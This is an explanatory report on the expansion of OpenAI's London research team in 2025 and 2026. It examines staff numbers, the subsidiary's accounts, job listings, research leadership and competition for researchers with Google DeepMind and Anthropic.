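# The expansion of OpenAI's London research team in 2025

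## How did OpenAI's London research team grow?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, opened an office in London in June 2023, its first outside the United States. The average number of people it employed in Britain doubled between 2024 and 2025. On 26 February 2026 the company announced that London would become its largest research hub outside the United States. The "research hub", as OpenAI calls its London research operation, is not a separate company or laboratory. The London staff work for OpenAI UK Ltd, a British subsidiary that files public accounts.

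Only some of those staff do research. Researchers design and train models and run experiments on them, usually with engineers who build the software and computing systems used for training. Policy staff deal with ministers and regulators. Sales, marketing and customer support staff, whose work OpenAI calls "go-to-market", find customers and help them use the products. OpenAI has often published a single headcount covering all these groups, so a bigger London office does not necessarily mean a bigger research team.

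Descriptions of the team's work often use a few technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant or agent. Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. Alignment is research on making AI systems act as people intend.

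### The first two years

OpenAI registered its British subsidiary on 21 September 2022, according to Endole's *Openai UK Ltd*, a page of company register data. It announced its London office nine months later, on 28 June 2023. OpenAI (2023) promised research, engineering and go-to-market teams there, and described their main task as advancing the company's research and engineering. It set no target for the teams' size.

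The team was tiny at first. City AM, in *OpenAI* (2025), reported from the subsidiary's accounts that the number of employees rose from 19 in the first accounting period, the 15 months to the end of 2023, to 55 in 2024. The 55 is almost certainly an average over the year, because British company law requires accounts to give the average number of employees. It covers all jobs, not just research. Even if all 19 of the first employees had been researchers, which the plan for a mixed office makes very unlikely, London would have been a small part of OpenAI's research at the end of 2023.

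### The memorandum of July 2025

On 21 July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, a voluntary statement of shared intentions that is not legally binding. It covers the use of AI in public services and business, infrastructure such as data centres, and the exchange of technical information between OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced models. It contains no commitment to hire anyone in London.

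In a press release accompanying the signing, OpenAI (2025) reported that its London team had grown to over 100, with people in research and engineering who contributed to its frontier models, and confirmed that it intended to increase its presence in Britain. The UK government's own release, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, linked the larger office to "building up its research and engineering teams". Neither release gave a number of new jobs, and OpenAI did not respond when City AM asked for one.

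OpenAI promised to share more details of the expansion "in the summer", but it appears not to have done so. Its next big British announcement, *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), came on 16 September and concerns a data centre project with the chipmaker Nvidia and the infrastructure company Nscale. It covers processors, sites and training in AI skills for British workers, but does not mention the London office. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025), published in October, sets out an agreement to give 2,500 Ministry of Justice employees access to ChatGPT, along with an option for British customers to store their data in the country. It does not mention London hiring either.

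OpenAI did not publish a plan against which its 2025 hiring could be measured. The remaining evidence is a company statement from the middle of the year, the annual accounts, and the headcounts OpenAI released in early 2026.

### The hub announcement

The London team grew in 2025, before OpenAI announced the hub, so the announcement cannot have caused that growth. MLex's *OpenAI London research hub reaffirms UK as leader for safe AI* (2026) summarises an official statement that the team was already contributing to Codex and to GPT-5.2, then a recent OpenAI language model, by 26 February 2026. In February, OpenAI gave the team the title of hub and promised it more responsibility in areas including evaluation and alignment.

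Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* put the London research staff at around 30 and noted that OpenAI had pledged more investment without specifying figures. OpenAI also declined to say how many new roles it would create, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*.

Business Recorder's *OpenAI to make London its biggest research hub outside US* (2026) gives the size of the "London team" as over 30 employees. This figure probably covers only the research team. OpenAI had over 100 London staff in July and reported about 200 two months after the article, and there is no sign that it lost about two thirds of its staff in between.

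OpenAI was committing to make London its "largest" research hub outside the US in the future, and even a small team could hold that rank if the other foreign offices had fewer researchers. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary by then, also spoke of the largest hub outside the US, while Tech.eu and MLex both described London as second to San Francisco. Those claims differ if OpenAI has a sizeable group of researchers in another American city. ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’* lists the reasons OpenAI gave for choosing London, chiefly the supply of people trained in machine learning and the sciences and the quality of British universities. Those reasons also held in 2023, so they do not explain the timing.

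### The King's Cross lease

In April 2026, when OpenAI employed around 200 people in London, it took its first permanent office there, 88,500 square feet in the King's Cross area. The office has room for 544 people and should open in 2027. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* places it in two Regent Quarter buildings, Jahn Court and the Brassworks Building.

Tech.eu's *OpenAI to move to first permanent London office* (2026) reports around 200 London staff, including around 30 researchers, or roughly one in seven. The researcher count was the same as in February, two months earlier. Two months is a short time to recruit specialists, and both figures are round, so this does not show that hiring had stalled. However, the total of 200 is not evidence of a surge in research staff after the announcement.

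The 544 places are the building's capacity, and OpenAI has not promised to fill them by any date. They are also not all for researchers. Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that handled the lease, lists research, engineering, customer support, policy, communications, marketing and sales among the teams that will move in. If researchers made up the same share of staff as in April 2026, a full building would have about 80 of them. OpenAI may well intend a different mix, given what it has said about London's role in research.

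The lease came days after OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data centre project from the previous September, over energy costs and regulation. ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push* quoted a spokesperson who still saw "huge potential" in the country.

The April headcount of roughly 200 is still the latest. Business Matters, a British business magazine, still used that figure in October 2026, when it reported on the subsidiary's accounts for 2025.

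### What the 2025 accounts record

Those accounts are the strongest evidence about 2025, because the company has to file them by law and the figures cover the whole year. Ingham (2026) reported the main figures in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. The table compares them with those for 2024; the 2024 headcount comes from City AM.

| OpenAI UK Ltd | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
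|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 55 | 110 | 2.0 times |
| Research and development costs | £48.2m | £117.8m | 2.4 times |
| Total staff costs | £60.7m | £258m | 4.3 times |
| Administrative expenses | £64.6m | £264.1m | 4.1 times |
| Turnover | £79.2m | £293m | 3.7 times |

The average of 110 for 2025 does not show how quickly the team grew during the year. The team averaged 55 people in 2024, had just over 100 in July 2025 and averaged 110 across 2025. These figures fit fairly steady hiring, with perhaps 75 people in January 2025 and something like 145 in December. The January and December numbers are interpolated, and the true ones could differ by a good deal. If they are roughly right, a large part of the growth to 200 happened in the first months of 2026 rather than in 2025.

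The £293m turnover in the table includes payments from OpenAI UK Ltd's American parent company, so it doesn't show how much British customers spent on ChatGPT. The British company carries out research and development for the group and charges the parent for it, as Ingham reported from the accounts. Multinational groups commonly work like this, partly because tax authorities expect related companies to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would. Hiring another researcher in London therefore raises turnover even if OpenAI gains no British subscribers. OpenAI attributed the increase in turnover to the expansion of its sales and marketing and its research and development activities.

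The same caution applies to the accounts for 2024. City AM presented them as a sign of how much money ChatGPT had brought in since its British launch. They show a profit of £4.1m and £42.4m in the bank, but also £42.2m of current liabilities, of which £39.8m was owed to other companies in the group. These figures look much more like those of a subsidiary funded by its parent than those of a business with booming local sales. Nobody could have settled the question from the accounts at the time, because OpenAI filed them under the lighter rules for small companies and, as Endole shows, they did not state turnover.

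Research costs are a closer guide to the research team's growth than headcount is, and they rose faster. But they can rise without a matching increase in the number of researchers, mainly because of share-based compensation, which is pay in company shares that accountants record at an estimated value. If an employee receives a new grant of 1,000 shares every year and the estimated value of a share doubles from £100 to £200, the cost of that year's grant rises from £100,000 to £200,000 even if nobody joins the team. OpenAI's shares gained a lot of value during 2025. Share awards made up £168m of the subsidiary's £258m in staff costs that year, compared with £87.3m for wages and salaries.

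Staff costs per employee rose by a factor of about 2.1 between 2024 and 2025. If research costs are mostly pay, and the cost per person doing research rose by the same factor, then a 2.4-fold increase in research costs requires only about 15 per cent more people. If the cost per person did not change, the research staff grew 2.4-fold. The accounts are consistent with either figure and anything in between, so they show that OpenAI's spending on London research more than doubled in 2025, but not whether its research staff did.

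Spending figures also hint that other parts of the office grew faster. Research costs were about three quarters of administrative expenses in 2024 and about 45 per cent in 2025. Taken at face value, spending on everything else rose around ninefold. The comparison is shaky, because the company may not have counted all of its researchers' share awards as research costs, and a change in how it classifies expenses would have the same effect as a change in whom it hired. Still, the figures are consistent with the office's makeup by the following spring, when most people there were not researchers. They also fit with OpenAI's commercial interests in Britain, which in July 2025 it ranked among its top three markets for paid subscribers and for developers who build on its models.

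### Thirty researchers among more than a hundred staff

The figures of "30 researchers" and "over 100 staff" are counts of different groups. The larger figure includes sales, policy and support staff, as well as engineers, some of whom work on frontier models without the title of researcher. The July 2025 statement grouped "research and engineering" together when describing who contributed to those models, but by April 2026 OpenAI was listing the two separately.

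OpenAI UK Ltd appears to count the work of many engineers as research and development, as companies generally may when engineers are solving new technical problems. If only 30 people had generated its £117.8m of research and development costs, each would have cost almost £4m, far above the subsidiary's average. Larger share awards for researchers, or costs other than pay, could account for some of the gap, but the inclusion of engineers is the simpler explanation. The subsidiary also recorded £4.7m of income from a government tax credit for research and development, which likewise isn't limited to the work of people with research job titles.

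OpenAI gave a number for its London researchers in February 2026 and again in April, but there is no comparable figure for the start of 2025. The team must have grown a good deal since 2023, when the whole subsidiary had an average of 19 employees. How much of that growth happened in 2025 can only be inferred from total staff and costs.

### London and Dublin

London is the larger of OpenAI's two main offices in Britain and Ireland, but Dublin is its European headquarters, mostly for legal reasons. Ireland, unlike Britain, is in the European Union, and in February 2024 the Irish data protection regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its single establishment in the EU (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*). That makes the Irish regulator OpenAI's main supervisor on personal data across the EU.

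OpenAI has given hiring numbers for Dublin, which it did not do for London. It announced 250 new jobs in Dublin in July 2026 and another 200 in October, when it had just over 120 employees in Ireland. IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign companies, supported the October investment. The new Dublin offices, in a converted warehouse in the docklands, cover about 88,000 square feet, almost the same as those at King's Cross. OpenAI planned to move in from December 2026.

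The October plan includes an "applied AI lab", which could be confused with the London hub because of its name. Stan describes it as a deployment unit where engineers help customers build on OpenAI's existing models, the second such unit after one in Singapore. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, Applied AI Lab, in Dublin*, lists the technical roles as solutions engineers, privacy engineers and "forward deployed" engineers, who work directly with customers. Some of the other jobs are in sales and user support. The London hub's stated purpose is to develop new frontier models, which the lab does not do.

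## What do the London researchers work on, and who directs them?

When OpenAI named London a research hub in February 2026, it announced that researchers there would "own key components" of its frontier model development. The company statement, which Tech.eu quoted, lists data, evaluation, alignment and reliability as areas of work. It does not identify the components or give the number of people in each area. A City AM article that quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, does not detail what the London team had contributed to GPT-5.2 or to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

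OpenAI's job listings give more detail. They are evidence of what the company wanted a new hire to do and which team they would join, but not of whether it filled the posts.

### The four announced areas

Data work supplies the material models learn from. For pretraining, this is mostly choosing and cleaning very large amounts of text. Later in training, much of the material comes from people who write example answers or judge a model's answers. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Human Data* describes a team that turns this feedback into training data and tests, and also produces synthetic data, which is generated by software. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the main model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly.

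Researchers use evaluations for both safety and product improvement. Before a release, they test whether the new version writes better code, for example, and whether it helps with dangerous requests more often. They also need evaluations during development to choose between training methods.

OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* describes the third area in some detail. The researchers run experiments on whether models follow people's intentions, including when someone is trying to make the models misbehave. They train models to be calibrated, so that when a model gives 100 answers with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 are right. They also work on scalable oversight, finding ways for people to supervise models on tasks too long or difficult to check unaided.

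Reliability is the vaguest of the four. In the announcement, it seems to mean that a model behaves consistently when people use it. In OpenAI's engineering listings for London, it mostly refers to the computer systems that train models. A researcher working on the first kind might try to make a model invent fewer facts, while an engineer working on the second might try to stop a broken chip from halting a training run.

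The word "own" is not much clearer. OpenAI uses it freely when recruiting. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* says a single employee will "own and pursue a research agenda", and its *Applied AI Engineer, Codex Core Agent* says a whole team owns "making the agent better". In both cases, it means being responsible for a piece of work. The London researchers could own a component in this sense without setting their own priorities, controlling a share of OpenAI's computing power or having any say over when the company releases a model.

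### Training research

OpenAI recruits researchers in London in large part to make its models more capable. GB News' *UK set for jobs boost* (2026) omits this work from its summary of London's new responsibilities, which it says particularly concern safety, reliability and performance evaluation.

The clearest evidence of what the London researchers work on is *Researcher, Training*, a job listing OpenAI advertised in early June 2026. The post is in London, on the team that produces the company's large language models. The listing mentions architecture, long-context and efficient attention, optimization and the science of scaling.

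Architecture is the design of a model's parts and the connections between them. One of those parts, attention, lets a model relate each word in a text to the others. In the standard design, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. More efficient kinds of attention reduce the computation required, which makes it practical for a model to work with a long context, such as a whole book or a large body of code. Optimization is the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Researchers who study scaling use small training runs to predict the results of large ones, so they can drop a bad idea before spending a lot of money on it.

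This is central to building a frontier model. OpenAI wanted applicants who had already contributed to major training runs, and the person it hired would design new architectures for its flagship models. All of this is consistent with the February statement, which mentioned "frontier model development", but the four areas alone suggest a team more focused on safety than the one OpenAI was recruiting for.

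OpenAI also recruits London engineers to build the software that training depends on. The *Training, Process Management Engineer* works on the system that starts and coordinates training programs, in the largest cases across hundreds of thousands or even millions of machines and chips. The *Software Engineer, Platform Systems* works on tools for finding slow or faulty machines among them. Failures are routine at this scale. If a run used 100,000 chips and each failed on average once in five years, about 55 would fail every day. GB News described the London staff from 2023 as focused on software and infrastructure for model development, so this may be one of the office's oldest specialities.

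### Codex and protection against misuse

OpenAI advertised the Codex Core Agent job in San Francisco, New York, Seattle and London. The team's engineers test the agent on real programming tasks, study where it fails, and change its instructions and tools to improve it. What appears to be an earlier version of the listing did not include London, so OpenAI probably extended an existing American team there.

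OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Codex for Teams* (2026), dated 7 March, advertised a job in London only. It describes the Codex team as a mix of research, engineering, design and product staff who train the underlying model and build the product around it. London's contribution to Codex could therefore have come from researchers, engineers or both.

Some of OpenAI's safety jobs in London are outside its research organization. In the job listing *Software Engineer, Integrity Foundations*, OpenAI said it was creating a "0→1 team in London", built from scratch within applied engineering, to design systems that detect harmful uses of its products and act on them. *Data Scientist, Safety* is a job in Trust and Safety that covers fraud and abuse as well as misuse and misalignment. OpenAI has also recruited in London for a specialist in protecting its platforms from misuse, who would have to weigh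 the harms a detection system misses against its false alarms.

Alignment researchers try to change how a model behaves, while integrity staff mostly look for people misusing it. OpenAI could therefore add safety staff in London without doing more alignment research there.

### Alignment, reasoning and post-training

There is less evidence of alignment research in London than of training research. OpenAI lists the Alignment job under San Francisco but says the role may be based there or in London, "subject to team needs and location approval".

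The evidence on data work is similarly mixed. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Research* job involves building the systems that collect human feedback. One job board listed it with two locations in February 2026, and another, which titled the job *Software Engineer*, gave them as London and San Francisco. But the full text of the listing mentions only San Francisco, and by June OpenAI's own careers page listed only that city. OpenAI may have dropped London, or the job boards may have made a mistake.

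Two other important research jobs were open only in San Francisco. One was the post-training job. The other, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*, was on the team behind o1 and o3, earlier OpenAI models that work through a problem at length before answering. That team relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes it more likely to use the approaches that led to good ones.

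The listings suggest that London is strongest in the early part of model development, including architecture, pretraining and the software for large training runs, while most of the later stages stay in San Francisco. But this is based on only a handful of vacancies, many undated. London employees may already do post-training or reasoning research that OpenAI didn't need to advertise, and some of the Codex work is probably close to that.

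No published alignment or safety research appears to be credited specifically to the London team. This is weak evidence that the team has done none, because OpenAI's papers usually list the company but not the office where each author works.

### The work before 2026

Most of the research listings date from 2026, so they can't establish what the team was doing during the 2025 expansion. London research listings from 2025 are hard to find. OpenAI's other London listings from that year include *International Readiness Lead, EMEA* (2025), from April, which involved helping customers adopt its products. *Developer Experience Engineer* (2025), from September, involved writing demonstrations and tutorials for outside programmers. *Head of Global Affairs* (2025), from the end of October, was a government relations post.

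OpenAI may still have hired many researchers in London that year. Companies take listings down once they fill a job, and they often approach experienced researchers directly.

In 2024 OpenAI advertised for a London manager for its Review and Training Platform, which supplied human feedback and evaluations to teams across the company. Another listing, *Frontend Engineer, Review & Training Platform (London)*, was for the same group. Data and evaluation, two of the four areas in the 2026 announcement, were therefore already part of OpenAI's plans for London before the 2025 expansion.

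The best evidence about training research in 2025 comes from Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher who publicly recruits for the London training team. In June 2026 Clark credited the team with gains on every model release of the past year. If that is right, the team was already affecting OpenAI's main models by the second half of 2025. Clark had a reason to praise a team he was recruiting for, and a "gain" could be anything from a small saving in training costs to a major new ability. But the claim is more specific than anything in the company's announcement, and it fits the subjects in the Training listing.

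### The research and site leaders

Chen and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, jointly lead research across the company, including in London. OODA Loop carried part of an interview the two gave during a visit to London in 2025, which describes them as the company's "twin heads of research".

Chen has described the research culture as "bottom-up", with researchers encouraged to pursue their own ideas. According to British Business Excellence Awards, he also spoke of researchers' lines of work becoming bets for the whole company. On this account, a London researcher's project could become a priority for OpenAI. But large training runs are expensive, and the central leadership presumably decides which ideas get one.

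Phoebe Thacker is the senior figure in the London office. In April 2026, ITPro identified her as London site lead and global head of data research programmes. The site lead job is probably a coordinating role. When OpenAI advertised for a manager of its Review and Training Platform in 2024, it wanted the same person to be site lead for a wider group, the Research Platform, with duties that included hiring, coordinating projects and "setting culture for London". Thacker's job may differ from that one, and OpenAI does not seem to have said whether London's training researchers report to her.

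Clark's formal relationship to the London team is also unclear. The Org's *Aidan Clark*, a third-party career record, lists him as a member of OpenAI's technical staff since July 2022. He therefore joined before OpenAI had a British subsidiary and was not one of the 2025 hires.

Nikolay Savinov joined in June 2026 to work on pretraining and help the London team grow. That month, in a post that Backlist reproduces, his colleague Samuel Smith invited pretraining researchers to join them in London to work on architecture, long context and the science of scaling. These subjects nearly match those in the Training listing, which suggests that Smith and Savinov belong to the team Clark was recruiting for.

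Smith's post began with his excitement at a meeting invitation from "Noam". This was probably Noam Shazeer, whom OpenAI had just hired to lead its research on model architecture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026). If so, the London researchers were in contact with him almost at once, though the invitation doesn't show that they report to him.

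OpenAI does not appear to have publicly named any researcher it hired in London during 2025. The people now most visible in recruiting for the team are a useful guide to its work in 2026, but not to who carried out the 2025 expansion.

OpenAI's central organization has also changed since the hub announcement. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company merged its safety and research groups under a new vice-president role as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, was leaving. Any London researchers in the safety group presumably moved with it.

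### A branch of company-wide teams or a separate programme?

The job listings suggest that the London researchers are local members of company-wide teams, rather than part of a separate London research programme. OpenAI says its Training team produces models for the rest of the company, and it expects the Platform Systems engineers to work with researchers "across the organization". The Alignment hire could work in either of two cities and the Codex Core Agent hire in any of four, which would be odd if each office had a separate programme.

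OpenAI does advertise local teams when it has them. *Software Engineer, ChatGPT Infrastructure* describes a job with "our London-based team", which builds systems that keep ChatGPT running under heavy use. The Integrity Foundations listing also refers to a new team in London. The Training and Alignment listings contain no such phrase, even though OpenAI published the Training listing months after naming London a hub.

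The main evidence for a separate programme is the promise that researchers in London "will own" components, but a group can be responsible for a component and still belong to a larger team. The London members of the Training team might, for example, develop the attention method for the next model while colleagues in San Francisco decided what else went into it. The promise was also about the future, so listings from the first months of 2026 may describe an arrangement that OpenAI was planning to change.

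The London hub has a research programme of its own if a leader there can start a large project and assign computing power to it without approval from San Francisco. Otherwise, it is closer to a branch. OpenAI does not seem to have published the reporting lines that would show who makes these decisions.

According to the 2024 manager listing, OpenAI UK Ltd "controls the hiring and management of this position". This is more likely to be a legal statement about who the employer is than a sign of local control. The same manager would have run a platform serving the whole of OpenAI, and the British company charges its American parent for the research it does. London researchers can have a British employer and still take their research direction from California.

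### Policy staff and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's best-known London employees work outside research. In December 2025 the company appointed George Osborne, a former Chancellor of the Exchequer (the British finance minister), to lead OpenAI for Countries, its programme for working with governments. Peers reported in *OpenAI Lands Its British Politician* that Osborne would do the job from London. The appointment brought the office a lot of attention at the end of its year of expansion but did not add to the research team.

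Brittany Smith is OpenAI's head of UK policy and partnerships, according to an undated profile from the Centre for Science and Policy at the University of Cambridge. She seems to have held the post by April 2024, so this was probably not a 2025 appointment either. She had earlier helped build DeepMind's first policy and ethics research team, but her job at OpenAI is in policy.

Job titles can blur the distinction further. The *European AI Safety Policy Lead*, a London job from 2024, was in OpenAI's Global Affairs department, which deals with public officials. The holder would discuss safety rules and standards with policymakers, while an alignment researcher would test or train the models those rules cover.

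There seems to be no public evidence that OpenAI's London researchers have worked with the UK AI Security Institute, which is also in London. The July 2025 memorandum provides for technical exchanges between the institute and OpenAI, and it would be natural for the London researchers to take part. But the memorandum covers the company as a whole, and OpenAI could just as easily run the exchanges through its safety staff in San Francisco. The February 2026 statement about the hub does not mention the institute.

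## How does OpenAI compete for researchers in London?

OpenAI's main rivals for researchers in London are Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. DeepMind started in London in 2010, has belonged to Google since 2014 and still has its headquarters in the city. It employed around 2,000 people in the UK in February 2026, when OpenAI had about 30 researchers in London, according to City AM.

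DeepMind's 2,000 staff include people who don't do research, so a fairer comparison is with OpenAI's whole London staff of around 200. By that measure, DeepMind is about ten times larger. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the recognition sought by a union campaign would cover around 1,000 staff tied to DeepMind's London office. This could be consistent with the 2,000 figure, because unions often don't represent managers and some of DeepMind's British staff may work outside London.

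Anthropic's London office has grown about as fast as OpenAI's. Anthropic's British subsidiary went from six employees in 2023 to 43 in 2024, according to City AM's *Anthropic*, a report on the subsidiary's accounts. Anthropic also set hiring targets in 2025, though not for London specifically. It planned to hire more than 100 people in Europe, and later that year it announced that it would triple its workforce outside the United States, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic plans global hiring surge as Claude usage accelerates outside the US*.

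In April 2026, the technology news site DIGIT reported that Anthropic was signing a new London lease, the same week that OpenAI announced its own in King's Cross. Anthropic's new office has room for 800 people, roughly four times its London headcount, according to Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*. That implies Anthropic had about 200 staff in London, almost the same number as OpenAI had that spring, but more room to grow.

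London also has new laboratories run by former DeepMind researchers. David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, launched Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* that the company raised $1.1bn in April 2026, Europe's largest ever first funding round. Four of the six cofounders it later added came from DeepMind. But the company has existed only since November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026, so it can't have had much effect on OpenAI's hiring in 2025.

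### OpenAI's offer to researchers

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, acknowledged in February 2026 that the company had hired from DeepMind. He promised pay "very competitive with what Google DeepMind is offering" and also promoted OpenAI's "bottom-up" research culture. City AM, citing the pay website Levels.fyi, reported that total packages for senior AI engineers at Google in the UK were on course for well over £1m.

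The London Training job that OpenAI advertised in June 2026 offered £170,000 to £445,000 plus equity. OpenAI also offered help with relocation, so it was open to hiring people who worked outside London.

Equity can be worth more to a recruit than salary, particularly just before the company's valuation rises. In *OpenAI’s New Weapon in Talent War With Google*, Victor described an earlier campaign in which OpenAI's recruiters offered Google researchers shares priced at a $27bn valuation, ahead of a share sale that would value OpenAI at more than $80bn. A $3m package at the old valuation would be worth almost $9m at the new one, ignoring any dilution from new shares. The recruiters also promised more access to the specialised chips that researchers need for experiments. Victor's report concerns Google as a whole, so it isn't evidence of what OpenAI offered in London in 2025.

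Chen's point about culture addresses a complaint at DeepMind. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to current and former staff, the laboratory had become more focused on improving and selling Gemini, Google's main family of models, at the expense of open-ended science. By April 2025 DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research, with a six-month embargo on some papers. But OpenAI also sells products, and its London training researchers work on its flagship models. A researcher who mainly wants to avoid commercial work might prefer a new laboratory or a university.

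In May 2026, London accounted for 32 of OpenAI's nearly 700 vacancies worldwide, or less than 5 per cent, according to City AM's *London AI jobs boom as Anthropic salaries hit £630k*. Anthropic had more than 40 vacancies there, including 12 in AI research and engineering.

### Pay in the 2025 accounts

OpenAI UK Ltd had an average of 110 employees in 2025. It spent £87.3m on wages and salaries, or about £794,000 per employee, and its share-based compensation was £168m, or about £1.53m per employee. Ingham reported that total staff costs, including pensions and other benefits, were about £2.3m per employee.

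These averages are a poor guide to what a typical researcher earns. They cover all staff, including those in sales and policy, and the accounts do not appear to give separate figures for each group. A few very large awards could also account for much of the total. If ten of the 110 employees had share awards costing £10m each, the remaining £68m would average £680,000 for each of the other 100, less than half the overall average.

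Even the £794,000 looks too high for an ordinary salary. It is far above the top of the advertised range for the Training job, and many of the 110 people had jobs that usually pay less than research. Bonuses and joining payments could explain some of the difference.

Payroll tax might explain some of it too. Anthropic's British subsidiary paid £1.6m in social security costs on £12.3m of wages in 2024, or about 13 per cent. At that rate OpenAI would have owed more than £11m on its wages alone. But subtracting wages and share awards from its £258m of staff costs leaves only about £2.7m for everything else. OpenAI probably included most of the tax in its figure for either wages or share awards, which would make the average salary or the average share award look higher than it was.

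The £168m share figure is also an estimate, because OpenAI's shares have no public market price. Accountants generally spread the cost of an award over the period an employee must work to earn it, so the figure is not what staff received in 2025. The shares could end up being worth much more or much less. OpenAI has let employees sell some shares to investors, but Sam Altman said in September 2026 that the company would not go public that year.

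OpenAI's share awards are also high outside London. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* is based on figures shown to investors, which covered about 4,000 staff. The London average of £1.53m is roughly $2m, about a third more. London may have had a higher proportion of highly paid recruits, or the two figures may reflect different accounting methods.

Anthropic's British accounts for 2025 would make the best comparison with OpenAI's. Companies House's *Company Overview for ANTHROPIC LIMITED (14604577)* gives a deadline of 30 September 2025 for the 2024 accounts, which suggests that the 2025 accounts were due by the end of September 2026. The press does not seem to have reported any figures from them. The two subsidiaries can be compared using their 2024 accounts.

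| | Anthropic UK, 2024 | OpenAI UK Ltd, 2024 | OpenAI UK Ltd, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 43 | 55 | 110 |
| Total staff costs | £24m | £60.7m | £258m |
| Staff costs per employee | £560,000 | £1.10m | £2.35m |
| Wages per employee | £286,000 | not reported | £794,000 |
| Share-based pay per employee | £223,000 | not reported | £1.53m |

OpenAI's cost per employee was about twice Anthropic's in 2024. The gap is more than fourfold if Anthropic's 2024 figure is compared with OpenAI's for 2025, but much of that difference comes from the increase in OpenAI's own costs between the two years. Even the 2024 comparison is rough, because City AM did not say whether Anthropic's headcount of 43 was an average for the year or a year-end count. If it was a year-end count, many of those people had received only a few months' pay, and Anthropic's true annual cost per employee was higher.

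Job advertisements, however, suggest that Anthropic pays more. In August 2025 it offered £225,000 to £340,000 for a research engineer in London, according to Sifted's *Anthropic offers £340k to top AI talent in European hiring spree* (2025). By May 2026 its highest advertised salary for research engineering was £630,000 before shares, while several OpenAI engineering jobs in London offered close to £450,000 plus equity. To compare offers, a researcher would also need to know the size of each share award, which neither company advertises, and guess how each company's value would change.

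### Movement between the companies

OpenAI hires people who leave DeepMind, but Anthropic seems to hire more of them. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, found that 25 per cent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Nolan reported these figures, which cover DeepMind's staff worldwide. They do not show how many people moved between employers in London, and most of the period falls after 2025.

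Zeki also found that DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI gained the most. Other companies were hiring much more, but DeepMind was still growing worldwide. It hired about two people for these jobs for each one who left, down from about 12 in 2023. OpenAI's ratio in 2025 was 5.7 to one and Anthropic's was 22 to one. Zeki compiled its data from public information and may have missed some people.

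The best-known recent moves by researchers are weak evidence about OpenAI's London team, and all of them happened after 2025. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, left Google for a company-wide job at OpenAI in June 2026. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic at almost the same time, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed.

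In a clearer London case, Anthropic hired the three founders of Humanloop in August 2025, along with most of the start-up's engineers and researchers. Humanloop made tools for testing language models. No public record seems to identify a researcher who moved between DeepMind and OpenAI's London office that year, in either direction. Chen's acknowledgement makes it likely that some people left DeepMind for that office, but he did not say how many or where they worked.

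A few departures would matter much more to OpenAI's London team than to DeepMind. If three of 30 researchers left, the team would lose a tenth of its members, and possibly everyone who knew a particular part of the training system. DeepMind could lose three people from most of its projects and still have colleagues in London to take over. That risk gives OpenAI a reason to offer share awards that people earn only by staying.

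### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause prevents someone from joining a rival for a set period after leaving a job. English courts enforce these clauses only if they go no further than reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests. Garden leave has a similar effect, but the person stays employed on full pay while away from work during a notice period.

TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (April 2025) reported, citing other reports and former employees, that DeepMind's non-compete rules kept some staff, especially those working on Gemini, from joining rivals for months. Some senior researchers reportedly faced a full year of paid leave. Google defended its non-competes as standard.

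Such restrictions could have slowed OpenAI's growth in London. A researcher who resigned from DeepMind in April 2025 and faced a year's restriction could not have started at OpenAI until April 2026, so some of the people OpenAI recruited in 2025 may have started only later. No public case confirms this, and a restriction of a few months would have made much less difference.

The government began considering a change in the law late in the year. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) appeared on 26 November and invited responses until 18 February 2026. Mondaq summarised the options as a limit on how long clauses can last, a complete ban, a ban below a salary threshold, and that ban combined with a three-month limit for people who earn more.

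One suggested threshold was £125,140, the income at which the top rate of income tax begins (Global Workplace Insider, 2025). OpenAI's London Training job starts at £170,000, so a ban that applied only below the threshold would not help AI researchers at that level, while the combined option would free them after three months.

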